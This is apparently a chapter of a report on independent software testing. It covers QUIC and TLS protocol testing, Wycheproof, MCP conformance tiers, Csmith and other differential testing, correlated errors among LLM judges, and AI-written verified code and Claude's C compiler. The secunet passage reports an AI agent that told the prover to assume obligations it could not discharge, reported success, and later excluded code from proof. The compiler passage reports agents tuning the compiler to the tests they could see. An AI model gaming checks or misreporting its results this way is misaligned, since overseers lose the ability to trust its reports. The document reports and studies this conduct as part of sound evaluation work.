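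Running two programs against each other also tests only the messages they happen to exchange. Galois' *QUIC Testing, a Quick Replication* points out that these exchanges are long and complicated, but how much of the standard they cover depends on the choices of the other program's developers. McMillan and Zuck (2019), in *Formal specification and testing of QUIC*, give an example from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. TLS prescribes how a server should respond when a client asks for a version it doesn't support. Existing clients never asked for future versions, so this behaviour often went untested, and many servers got it wrong. Browsers worked around the faulty servers by retrying with older versions of TLS. Attackers could then force a browser back to an old, weak version, as in the POODLE attack of 2014.

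### Tests generated from a formal specification of QUIC

McMillan and Zuck wanted to know what interoperability tests had missed in QUIC, which was then still a draft standard. They used a language called Ivy to write a formal specification of the messages that QUIC programs exchange. The specification works as a monitor that records the connection and checks each new packet against a list of conditions. One condition is that a sender must not reuse a packet number, so the monitor records every number each side has used.

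The same conditions also generate tests. At each step the tester picks a kind of message at random, and a constraint solver (software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) fills in random contents that the specification allows. The tester acts as the client, sends the message to a real server, and checks the server's replies with the monitor. It can also act as the server to test clients. If a client and a server ever break the specification when run together, there must be a test that one of them would fail on its own.

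The researchers chose the four servers with the best results in QUIC's interoperability tests, but dropped one early on because of a compatibility problem. They ran the tests in batches of 1,000, limiting each run to 100 protocol events on one connection. Of the 27 errors they found, 12 showed up as crashes, 13 as violations of the specification and two as a failure to make progress. The table gives their estimates of the causes, with the number of errors that appeared only under unusual or adverse traffic.

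| Cause | Errors | Needed unusual traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Messages in an unexpected order | 7 | 7 |
| Requirement never implemented | 5 | 2 |
| Code that earlier tests had not exercised | 4 | 3 |
| Unexpected value in a message | 3 | 3 |
| Message arriving as a timer ran out | 3 | 3 |
| Arithmetic overflow | 1 | 0 |
| Cause not known | 4 | Not known |

The tester's traffic was unusual, but it contained only messages that the specification allowed. In one case the server sent an overlong block of data and filled the excess with whatever was in its memory, much like the "Heartbleed" bug of 2014. The monitor caught this because the extra bytes did not match what the server had sent earlier for the same position in the file. This fault appeared about once in 20,000 events, or 40 minutes of testing, while most of the other faults appeared within a few minutes.

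Another error exposed a flaw in the standard. A server stopped sending data when the client's network address kept switching between two values. The server waited for a timer before checking the new address, and each switch reset the timer. McMillan and Zuck realised that an attacker who copied a client's packets and resent them from elsewhere could cause a similar problem for any server that followed the draft. A later version of the standard included countermeasures. They found the flaw because they also watched for servers that stopped making progress, which can be a sign of trouble even when the specification is wrong.

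The experiment is good evidence that programs can work well together and still contain many errors. To McMillan and Zuck's knowledge, earlier testing had found none of the 27 errors, although developers already knew of two. The testing itself took about four weeks of one engineer's time. But there was no comparison group, so four weeks of some other method might have done as well. Programs written for a changing draft also probably have more errors than mature ones.

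The oracle was not fully independent of the servers either. When a server sent something that the formal specification forbade, McMillan and Zuck had to decide which was wrong, and they often loosened the specification. They dropped the draft's requirement about the order of the first packet numbers, partly because the servers seemed to ignore it. A misreading shared by all the servers' developers could have entered the specification in the same way.

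They also concluded that much, perhaps most, of the standard could not usefully be tested from outside. For example, the draft requires a certain identifier to be unpredictable, which no test of outputs can establish. Their specification allows a server to resend lost data but can't require it to do so eventually, because a tester never knows whether the data is lost or late. The specification also left out how programs should handle errors. *Verifying QUIC implementations using Ivy* (2025) describes later work that filled some of these gaps, using a newer draft and seven implementations.

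Outsiders can run tests of this kind without a formal specification or the developers' cooperation. In *Observing the Evolution of QUIC Implementations*, Piraux, De Coninck and Bonaventure describe a suite that checks key features by connecting to QUIC servers on the public internet. They ran it for a semester and watched the implementations change.

### Known answers and known attacks

In cryptography, testers can often use known-answer tests, which pair a fixed input with the published correct output. The cipher AES, for example, has only one correct output for a given key and block of text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses such tests to certify implementations of its approved algorithms. These tests are good at catching arithmetic mistakes, because an error in a cipher usually scrambles the entire output. Most of them use well-formed inputs, though, so they can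 miss flaws that attackers exploit with malformed ones.

In elliptic-curve key exchange, each side receives a point from the other and combines it with a secret number. Both sides are supposed to use points on an agreed curve, but an attacker may send points that are not on it, chosen so that the replies reveal the secret piece by piece. A library that computes with these points instead of rejecting them can still give the right answer for every valid point, and so pass every known-answer test that uses valid points.

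Google (2016) released Project Wycheproof to catch failures like this. Its cryptographers surveyed the research literature and turned most of the known attacks into tests. They wrote the first set in Java because its common interface for cryptography let them run one suite on libraries from several suppliers. *wycheproof*, a guide from the security company Trail of Bits, says the tests found vulnerabilities in major libraries, including in a signature algorithm in OpenJDK (the open-source version of Java), a key-exchange algorithm in Bouncy Castle and the JavaScript package "elliptic". The guide lists notable cases rather than a failure rate, so a buyer can't use it to estimate how likely the next library is to fail.

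Project Wycheproof bases its tests on published attacks, whereas other suites are written by going through a standard clause by clause. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, different inputs should be difficult for the two methods, which is when a second suite helps most. Wycheproof also has a modest defence against false oracles, because it marks each test as valid, invalid or "acceptable", and a library may either accept or reject an "acceptable" input. But the suite is visible, and it doesn't cover unpublished attacks. The project has since moved from Google to community maintenance and takes new tests from contributors.

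### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for messages between AI applications and outside tools, such as databases or calendars. Most programmers use it through a software development kit (SDK), a library that handles the messages for them. MCP's *SDK Tiers* sorts the official SDKs into three tiers. Tier 1 SDKs must pass all the conformance tests, Tier 2 SDKs must pass at least 80 per cent, and Tier 3 has no minimum. The top two tiers also have requirements for fixing bugs and writing documentation.

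Until 2026, the Model Context Protocol's tests could lag behind its standard, so an SDK could score 100 per cent while lacking major new features. To fix this, the project made a rule for new features that change what one program can observe about another. Before such a feature becomes final, it must have a test scenario, and a reference implementation must pass it. A separate file lists every "must" and "should" in the feature's specification, with either the check that covers it or the reason it was left out. Carleton (2026), who leads the conformance work, says the revision of 28 July 2026 was the first to come under this rule.

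One new feature lets a server set how many milliseconds a client may reuse an answer. The file links the rule that this number can't be negative to a check on the server's messages. A companion rule, that clients should treat a negative number as zero, has no check because the messages don't show how a client manages its stored answers. *Conformance Coverage*, from the unofficial MCP toolkit mcpkit, reproduces these lists for 12 features. The figures in its June 2026 table add up to 79 requirements with a check, 78 excluded and two still waiting for a check.

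At least 18 of the exclusions are harmless because later changes made those requirements redundant or moved them out of the core protocol. Others concern security. Clients must store their login tokens confidentially, and servers must treat certain data that clients send back as if an attacker controlled it, but the messages don't show whether they do. Testers can sometimes check a consequence instead. For example, the suite tests whether servers reject this data if someone has tampered with it.

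The project also has a procedure for false oracles. If a test contradicts the specification, the specification prevails. An SDK team that objects to a test must cite the relevant text, and a maintainer of the test suite decides whether to label the test "disputed". Disputed tests don't count towards a tier until somebody resolves the dispute. This protects correct SDKs without letting a team drop an inconvenient test by itself. However, scores may leave out the clauses that people interpret differently, where two SDKs are most likely to be incompatible.

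A separate conformance project owns the suite, and the sponsor of each new feature must make sure that its tests get written. The feature's author often writes them. Each SDK team runs the suite on its own product and publishes the results. The SDKs' maintainers make up the working group that assigns the tiers. Carleton works for Anthropic, which created MCP, and leads work on login and authorisation for two of the SDKs. Most SDK teams therefore run tests that somebody else wrote, but they can see those tests in advance, and their peers grade the results. The main safeguard is that anyone can download the suite and repeat the measurement.

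Some published results are unflattering. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an audit of 19 August 2026, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server scenarios but only 10 of 50 client scenarios. Nearly all the failures involved OAuth, a standard way for a program to get permission to use an account. The SDK stayed in Tier 3. Around the same time, Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* listed five of the ten official SDKs in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and three in Tier 3.

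These percentages depend heavily on whether one counts checks or scenarios, since a scenario can contain many checks. In the Rust SDK's first run, which alexhancock posted on GitHub in *Conformance Testing*, the client passed 251 of 263 checks (95 per cent) but completed only 17 of 24 scenarios (71 per cent) without a failure or a warning. The first score would meet the 80 per cent threshold for Tier 2, but the second would not. The Rust SDK has since reached Tier 1.

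The software that calculates the tiers had a bigger counting problem during development. It ignored scenarios that crashed or never ran, so an SDK with no OAuth support could score 4 out of 4 when the correct score was 4 out of 23. In *feat: SDK tier assessment CLI and skill*, felixweinberger (2026) describes the error and how it was corrected before the tool went into use. An outsider who saw only "100 per cent" could not have spotted it. *Conformance evidence*, published by another unofficial MCP implementation, is a better example. It gives the exact version of the test software and a fingerprint of the tested code, and claims no tier or certification.

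Even a perfect MCP score covers only the form and order of messages. Suppose a model misunderstands a request and tells a database to delete a customer's records. If the message is well formed and the login is valid, every program involved has conformed to the standard. A conformance test for the model's mistake would need a standard that defines when deleting records is wrong, in terms a tester could check from outside. Most safety properties of AI models have no such standard, so a developer who disputes an outside evaluator's verdict usually can't cite a clause and ask for a ruling, as an Ada vendor or an SDK team can.

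## What comparing implementations with each other has found

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can still compare programs with each other. Suppose three people separately write the leap-year function, and a tester gives all three programs the year 2000. If two return "true" and one returns "false", at least one program is wrong. But if all three people missed the rule that centuries divisible by 400 are leap years, all three programs return "false" and the tester doesn't notice the error.

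Comparing implementations with each other is called differential testing. McKeeman (1998) gave it that name in *Differential Testing for Software*, after several years of testing compilers at the computer company DIGITAL. Its main attraction is that it saves people from working out the expected output for each input, which ordinary testing requires. A computer generates millions of inputs, and a person looks only at those that produce different outputs.

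### From a random input to a bug report

The first step is to generate an input. McKeeman graded inputs for C compilers into seven levels, from random characters up to complete programs that print their results. Random characters rarely test anything beyond the code that splits text into words. Programs that follow C's grammar and declare their variables test much more of the compiler. Even small inputs exposed faults. One compiler rejected the valid expression 1==1==1, and another crashed on the number 1E1000.

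The tester then runs the same input through several compilers and compares the results. A crash is always a bug and needs no comparison, but a difference in output may not be a bug, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler. McKeeman's system therefore reran each suspicious program with extra checks and discarded it if it broke the rules of C.

A random program that exposes a bug may be 500 or 600 lines long, and most of those lines have nothing to do with the bug, so the next step is to shorten it. The software removes a statement, or changes a constant to 1, and runs the test again. It keeps the change if the problem is still there and undoes it otherwise. McKeeman's system cycled through 23 such changes until none of them helped. This often took more than 10,000 compilations and typically left a few lines.

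Someone still has to decide which compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote provides a first guess, and a person can then check the short program against the standard. Differential testing can therefore find suspicious cases without an answer key, and it needs an oracle only to settle those cases.

McKeeman worked for the company whose compiler he was testing, so the testing wasn't managerially or financially independent. His system discarded tests that crashed only the other compilers, because he wasn't trying to find their bugs. The comparison was independent, however, because those compilers did not come from the team under test. He also reported that developers disliked the method and objected that nobody would write such strange programs.

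### Csmith and the C compilers

The best-known use of the method is Csmith, a University of Utah tool that generates random C programs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If two compilers both translate the program correctly, the two checksums must match.

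Comparing compilers works only if the test program has only one correct result. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which the compiler may do anything. One example is adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose among several options, such as which of a function's arguments to evaluate first. A program that depended on either kind could give different results on two correct compilers, causing a false alarm.

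Csmith builds programs in ways that avoid some of these problems. For example, it gives variables a value when it creates them, and it never writes a function that calls itself. It tracks everywhere each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) could lead, and discards any new code that might follow an invalid pointer. It can't always predict the numbers in a calculation, so it puts risky arithmetic inside small functions that check for overflow first.

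Over three years the Utah team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 in GCC, both major open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. GCC's developers classed 25 of the bugs as serious enough to block a release. On at least eight occasions, programmers working on ordinary applications ran into a bug that Csmith had also found, which partly answers the objection that nobody would write programs like the ones Csmith generates.

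GCC and LLVM already had large test suites. Adding 10,000 random programs from Csmith to GCC's suite raised the share of lines tested only from 75.13 to 75.58 per cent, although the researchers had expected Csmith to reach parts of the compilers that the existing suites had missed. Most of the bugs Csmith found were probably in code that the existing tests already ran, and appeared only with unusual combinations of features. An outside suite can therefore find many bugs even when it barely increases the share of lines tested.

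Csmith also meets two of the conditions for independence fairly well. The Utah researchers did not answer to the compiler makers and could publish what they found. Anyone can download Csmith, but each run produces new programs, so a vendor can't tune its compiler to a fixed list. However, commercial companies did not welcome reports from people who weren't paying customers, so the researchers found a few bugs in each commercial product and moved on. The bug counts therefore reflect where the team spent its time more than which compiler was worst. The same tests can be run on compilers written by AI models, such as Claude's C compiler.

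Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. This is surprising after Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs often failed together. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that most of the bugs were in the stages that optimise a program, and each compiler does this work on its own internal version of the program. Another reason may be that Csmith is designed to avoid the obscure parts of the C standard, where two teams would be most likely to misread the same sentence. If every compiler had made the same mistake, Csmith could not have detected it.

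### What Csmith found in a verified compiler

One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had used a proof assistant to prove that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. The proof did not yet cover the front end, the part that reads the C program, and Csmith found six silent mistranslations there. One of them reversed the result of a comparison between −1 and a number that is always 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to cover more of the front end.

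Two other bugs involved the formal model of the PowerPC processor, which left out the size limit on a 16-bit instruction field. As a result, CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for the field. The developers had left out the limit because they assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such numbers. It did, so these bugs caused a visible failure instead of a wrong program. The team also found a handful of crashes.

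Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, though it found bugs in those stages of all the other compilers. By early 2011, the researchers had used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find a mistranslation.

CompCert's proof appears to have removed a kind of bug that tests kept finding in the other compilers. The tests still found errors in CompCert where the proof didn't apply, either because nobody had proved that code correct or because the model of the processor was incomplete. The proof and the tests are the two legs of argument that Bloomfield and Littlewood describe, and here their assumptions did differ. Csmith's developers had no special knowledge of CompCert's proof and did not have to trust its assumptions. However, CompCert is only one compiler, and Yang and colleagues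 say that nobody yet understands in detail which tests a proof makes unnecessary.

### Certificates that no authority would issue

When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate to show its identity. The browser must check a chain of signatures from that certificate back to an authority it trusts, along with dates, names and restrictions on what each certificate is for. The rules fill several long documents. In 2014, OpenSSL, a widely used library for such connections, came with 44 test certificates, only two of which tested whether it authenticated the other side.

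Csmith was designed to make only valid inputs, but Brubaker, Jana and colleagues deliberately made invalid ones in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. They collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet and combined pieces of them at random into "frankencerts", which have the right format but may break any of the rules about their contents. They signed these with an authority that all the libraries under test had been set to trust, so any rejection had to be for a reason other than an untrusted authority.

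The researchers ran 8,127,600 frankencerts through the libraries, and 62,022 of them triggered disagreements, in 208 distinct patterns. After reading the libraries' source code, they traced these patterns to 15 causes. Some were harmless, because the standard leaves a few decisions to each library, but others were severe. For example, version 1 certificates, an old type, have no field that says whether the owner may issue certificates to others. MatrixSSL accepted them as if every owner could, so anyone with a valid version 1 certificate could have forged a certificate for any website. Real certificates from the scan would have exposed only four of the 16 problems listed in the results.

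The MatrixSSL, OpenSSL and NSS libraries had all been certified under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic software. The certification covered their cryptography, but MatrixSSL's worst faults were in the code that determines which parties to trust.

A majority vote is only a first guess, because it can report a bug in a library that follows the standard. In one case, the libraries disagreed about a rule that lets a certificate authority forbid a lower authority from creating further authorities that issue certificates of their own. Under the standard, the last certificate in the chain may still belong to an authority. GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted such a chain, and all the other libraries wrongly rejected it. GnuTLS had implemented the rule correctly, while MatrixSSL accepted the chain only because it ignored the restriction altogether.

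Here, unlike in the Csmith study, several teams had misunderstood a rule in the same way. The researchers noticed the mistake only because two libraries behaved differently. The method missed a serious GnuTLS bug, which others found around the same time, because only badly formatted certificates triggered it and frankencerts are always well formatted.

### Cedar's formal model and its production code

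Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses differential testing to connect a proof to the software that customers run. Programmers use its language Cedar to write rules about who may do what, such as "interns may not create task lists", and Cedar's software uses them to allow or deny each request. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) lists Cloudflare, MongoDB and AWS among Cedar's users.

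*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team wrote Cedar's core twice, first as a model in the proof assistant Lean and then as production code in Rust. The model is about a tenth as long as the production code. The team proved several properties of the model, including that a request is always denied if any "forbid" rule applies to it. Those proofs do not directly cover the Rust code, so the team checks that the two versions agree by running both on millions of randomly generated rules and requests and investigating any difference. In 2024 each of these tests ran for six hours a day.

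Writing the proofs uncovered four bugs, and random testing uncovered another 21. Ten of the 21 were found by comparing the model with the production code. The other 11 were found by checks that need only one version, such as printing a rule, reading it back in and confirming that it hasn't changed.

The model was sometimes wrong. In one case it rejected "::", a valid internet address that the production code handled correctly. In another, the two versions measured the length of text differently, because "length" can mean the number of bytes or characters. The team decided that the feature would confuse users and dropped it. A proof about the model could not have revealed that problem, since each version was consistent with its own definition of length.

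Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that random testing missed. Three needed unusual inputs that the generator was unlikely to produce, three needed malformed inputs that it didn't try to produce, and three were in code that the tests never called. A buyer can learn more from this list than from the number of bugs found, because it shows where the tests provide little evidence.

Cedar's process is still in use. Torlak (2026) reports in *SymCert* that AWS modelled and proved five tools for analysing Cedar rules in one working day, and that its developers test production code against the resulting models. According to Lean's website, AWS releases a new version of Cedar only if the model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. However, testing checks that the model and code match on only a sample of inputs. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a method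 that avoids this weakness by generating the enforcement code from the specification and proving that the two correspond, but its language can express fewer rules than Cedar's.

AWS wrote both versions, so Cedar's process is not third-party testing. Both could also contain the same misunderstanding of what customers need. Outsiders can repeat the comparison because the model, code and tests are public.

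### When AI models disagree

Testers can compare AI models in the same way, by asking several of them the same questions and looking at where their answers differ. If a question has one correct answer and the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, and a person can find out which. But if two models disagree about whether a reply to a question about drug doses is responsible, there may be no specification to settle it. The disagreement is still useful because it identifies a case worth reviewing.

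Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may share a mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often this happens on two public leaderboards, one with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models' answers to 12,032. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

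Models can be expected to share more wrong answers than random choice would produce, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. It is more troubling that the more accurate two models were, the more often their remaining mistakes matched. Accuracy mattered more than whether the models came from the same company. Pairs from the same company did share more wrong answers, but on the first leaderboard the difference was only about two percentage points after accounting for the models' accuracy.

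Newer work finds the same pattern in models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. They measured the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err on the same items. They then converted the average correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

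n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open-weight models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91 to 93 per cent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

A correlation of 0.56 between two models' errors makes one much less useful for checking the other. If each model errs on 8 per cent of cases, the checker would be wrong on about 60 per cent of the cases that the first model gets wrong, compared with 8 per cent if their errors were independent.

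Some of this correlation may come from errors in the reference answers. Suppose two judges err independently on 4 per cent of cases, and 4 per cent of the reference answers are wrong. Where the reference answer is wrong, both judges will usually give the right answer and be marked wrong. Each would score about 92 per cent, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the reference answers at random and found that the correlation among the ten small judges hardly changed. But those judges were right only 63 per cent of the time, so a few wrong reference answers would make little difference to them. The effect could be large for very accurate judges, and the study does not identify the cause of their higher correlation.

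Other studies also find that using a different supplier doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a Gemma model, from another company, than those of a smaller Qwen model. The scores were 0.78 with the Gemma model and 0.52 with the smaller Qwen model, on a scale where 1 means two judges always err on the same claims. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different type of model built for making decisions. It suggests several possible causes, including similar training, overly literal reading and conventions the human graders never wrote down, but its data can't show which ones are responsible.

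*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as graders of long tasks, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on coding tasks. Each model tended to make different kinds of error. On coding tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements, which makes it a source of false oracles. But a low overlap doesn't prove independence. If overlap means the share of all errors that two graders have in common, independent graders that each err 10 per cent of the time would overlap by about 5 per cent, and graders that err 30 per cent of the time would overlap by about 18 per cent. The result still suggests that models differ more when they apply a detailed rubric to a long piece of work than when they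 choose between two answers.

Shared errors also distort scores. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. Models weaker than the judge scored too high because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. An outside evaluator who grades a new model with an older one could therefore understate what the new model can do, which is more dangerous than overstating it if the test is meant to detect a hazardous ability.

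A very different checker is more likely to make different mistakes, but it may also be less accurate. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models also made many more mistakes, and on the same test the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

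These studies mostly cover judgements on finished answers, so they don't show how much a verifier from another provider helps while an AI agent is still writing a program. For judging answers, Kim et al. and Hossain et al. both recommend checking the judges against a sample of cases with trusted answers. That sample has to come from a source other than the models.

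## Proved and AI-written software that failed outside tests

A prover, such as a proof assistant, accepts or rejects code by fixed rules, so it doesn't share a language model's errors of judgement. AI agents can now write proofs as well as programs, and a developer can leave an agent working until the prover accepts everything. Some mistakes still get through, and several case reports from 2026 describe how outside tests and readers found them.

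### Security software that passed its proofs

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an experiment at secunet, a German security company. AI agents wrote encryption algorithms, protocol software and a messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada designed for mathematical analysis. The tool GNATprove turns a SPARK program into proof obligations, small statements that must all be true, such as that an index never runs past the end of an array. Automatic solvers then try to prove, or "discharge", each obligation.

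The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove discharged all 49,280 of its proof obligations. A person wrote one component, which has 1,800 lines and 5,039 obligations. Agents wrote the other 75,900 lines, which have 44,241 obligations.

Many of these proofs establish less than the word "proved" suggests. For the standard hash functions, the cipher AES and the key-exchange algorithm X25519, the proofs show that the code computes what a mathematical model prescribes. For the protocols and the algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, they mostly show only that the program has no run-time errors, such as overflowing a number, reading outside an array or using a variable before it has a value. Code can meet that standard and still give wrong answers, as a leap-year function that returned "false" for every year would.

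Philipp therefore combined the prover with other checks. Known-answer tests compared the programs' outputs with published values. Interoperability tests connected the agents' programs to software written by others, such as OpenSSL and OpenSSH. Two tools, TIMECOP and dudect, checked for running times that depend on secret data, which a proof about outputs can't reveal. The agents saw the results and repaired their work until the checks passed. A human supervisor gave general direction, compared specifications with the published standards and watched for cheating, but wrote none of the agents' code or proofs.

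This took little human time. One algorithm, FrodoKEM, needed about six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer took about six weeks to produce a comparable version. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand, but bases the estimate on that single comparison.

### Two defects that no proof covered

FrodoKEM lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. It comes in three sizes, called parameter sets. One routine packs the bits of a message into a grid of numbers. The smallest size needs two bits per number and the larger ones need three or four, but the agent's routine always packed two.

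GNATprove didn't flag the mistake, because packing too few bits doesn't cause an overflow or a read outside an array. The known-answer tests for the smallest size also passed, because two bits is correct there. Only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. A tester who had run only the tests for the smallest size and assumed the other sizes worked too would have missed it.

The proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, not how many bits to pack. Philipp calls this case a correct proof of a wrong specification, but "incomplete" would be more accurate than "wrong".

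The other defect was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. After two computers agree on a secret, each of them derives several encryption keys from it. The agent swapped two fields in the formula:

Standard: key = HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

Agent: key = HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

K is the shared secret, H is a fingerprint of the opening messages, X is a letter that makes each key different, and ‖ means "followed by". The code runs without run-time errors in either order, so every proof obligation passed. The opening handshake with OpenSSH succeeded because it uses H but none of the derived keys. The first encrypted packet then failed because the two programs were using different keys.

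Two copies of the agent's program would have derived the same wrong keys and communicated without revealing the error. Testing against OpenSSH exposed it because OpenSSH's developers had followed the standard. The agent could see the test result and keep trying until it passed, but the only practical way to pass was to derive the right keys. Letting an agent see test results does less harm when the test is this hard to pass by a shortcut.

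A proof could have caught either mistake if someone had first formally specified the missing requirement. Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish such specifications. If the agent writes them, it may put the same misreading into both the specification and the code, and the prover will then confirm that the code meets the specification even though both are wrong.

The agent also sometimes weakened the checks. It told the prover to assume some obligations it could not discharge, then reported success. Human review caught this, and the agent's instructions now forbid it. The agent later excluded parts of the code from proof instead. Philipp could not ban that completely, because a few parts, such as the network connection code, have to be excluded. A count of discharged obligations is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the prover assumed and what it never examined.

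*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built proved programs to check the answers of other, untrusted programs. Independent reviewers, who had to back their objections with counterexamples, found errors that the agents' own tests had missed, both in the specifications and in unproved code. All the agents used models from one family, and the paper warns that their errors were not independent.

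### Claude's C compiler

In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written with a great many tests but no proof of correctness. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of the model worked side by side for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed about 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" suite of difficult programs from GCC's developers.

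Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because an agent with a faulty test "will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing suites, had the agents compile well-known open-source programs, and wrote new tests when he saw new kinds of mistakes. For the Linux kernel, he used GCC as the oracle. His software compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled by Claude's compiler, and the agents could narrow the search by compiling some of those files with GCC instead.

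Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the one-line program that beginners write first. According to *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the example in the project's own instructions failed on fresh installations of Fedora and Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. The compiler couldn't find two header files, which contain standard definitions that most C programs need.

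figitaki (2026), in *Fix #1*, traced the problem to a list of folders written into the compiler. It borrowed these headers from whatever copy of GCC was on the machine, but looked only in the folders that GCC versions 10 to 14 use. Newer Linux installations came with version 15 or later. The proposed fix added folders for versions 15 and 16, so version 17 could cause the same failure. One commenter reported that the fixed compiler still didn't work on NixOS, a version of Linux that arranges its files differently.

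This is a portability failure, in which behaviour shown in one setting does not hold in another. The torture suite contains many different programs, but the agents presumably ran them all on machines with an older GCC. More test programs on the same machines would not have revealed the missing folders, even if an outsider had written them and kept them secret. The simplest possible program revealed the problem once the first users ran it on other machines.

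Other testers' results also depended on the setting. *CCC vs GCC* reports that the compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of the Linux kernel without an error, but that linking them failed with about 40,000 missing references. Carlini had succeeded with the same version of Linux, so some difference between the two set-ups probably mattered. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, reports that one benchmark program crashed every time on an Arm processor but completed some runs on Intel and AMD ones.

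### When the builder can see an outsider's suite

GCC's developers wrote the torture suite long before Claude's compiler existed, so the tests were written independently of it. But the agents could run the tests at any time, and while many were failing, each agent picked one and worked on it. The 99 per cent score therefore partly measured how thoroughly the agents had fixed failures on those particular programs, which made it a less reliable guide to how the compiler would handle programs they had not seen.

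In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), the creator of LLVM, reached a similar conclusion by reading the code. He called the compiler a competent textbook implementation, but said some of its design choices suggested that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than build general solutions. He expected it to do poorly on programs unlike those in its tests, and thought the project's list of reported bugs supported this.

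*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) found that small new programs testing features such as recursion and decimal arithmetic usually produced the same output with Claude's compiler as with GCC. Claude's compiler did much worse on random programs. According to a report on the project's website, it mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith, the Utah generator, and 5 of 101 from a newer generator called YARPGen.

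Regehr (2026), whose research group made both generators, then tried to find out how extensive the problems were. He ran YARPGen until the compiler mistranslated a program, shortened that program to a few lines, and asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the bug it exposed. One of the bugs involved unsigned numbers, which can't be negative. In C, negating an unsigned 8 should give 4,294,967,288 on ordinary machines, but the compiler could treat the result as −8.

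After 11 such fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more mistranslations, and neither did Regehr's subsequent run of about 200,000 Csmith programs. The Csmith result is more informative because Codex had made its repairs in response to YARPGen failures. With 200,000 successes, the failure rate on such programs is below about one in 67,000, with 95 per cent confidence, by the formula for a run of passes. The original rate in the Csmith sample was about one in seven.

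A reasonable number of repairs could make the compiler general, at least for the part of C that the two generators cover. Regehr notes that it could have been too specialised for its original tests for this to be possible. Lattner was right that the compiler had unusual weaknesses outside its test suite, but many were shallow. Regehr described these as the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and said his group had probably never found one like them in GCC. He tested Codex's repairs but did not study them further, and he expected more bugs in parts of C that neither generator produces.

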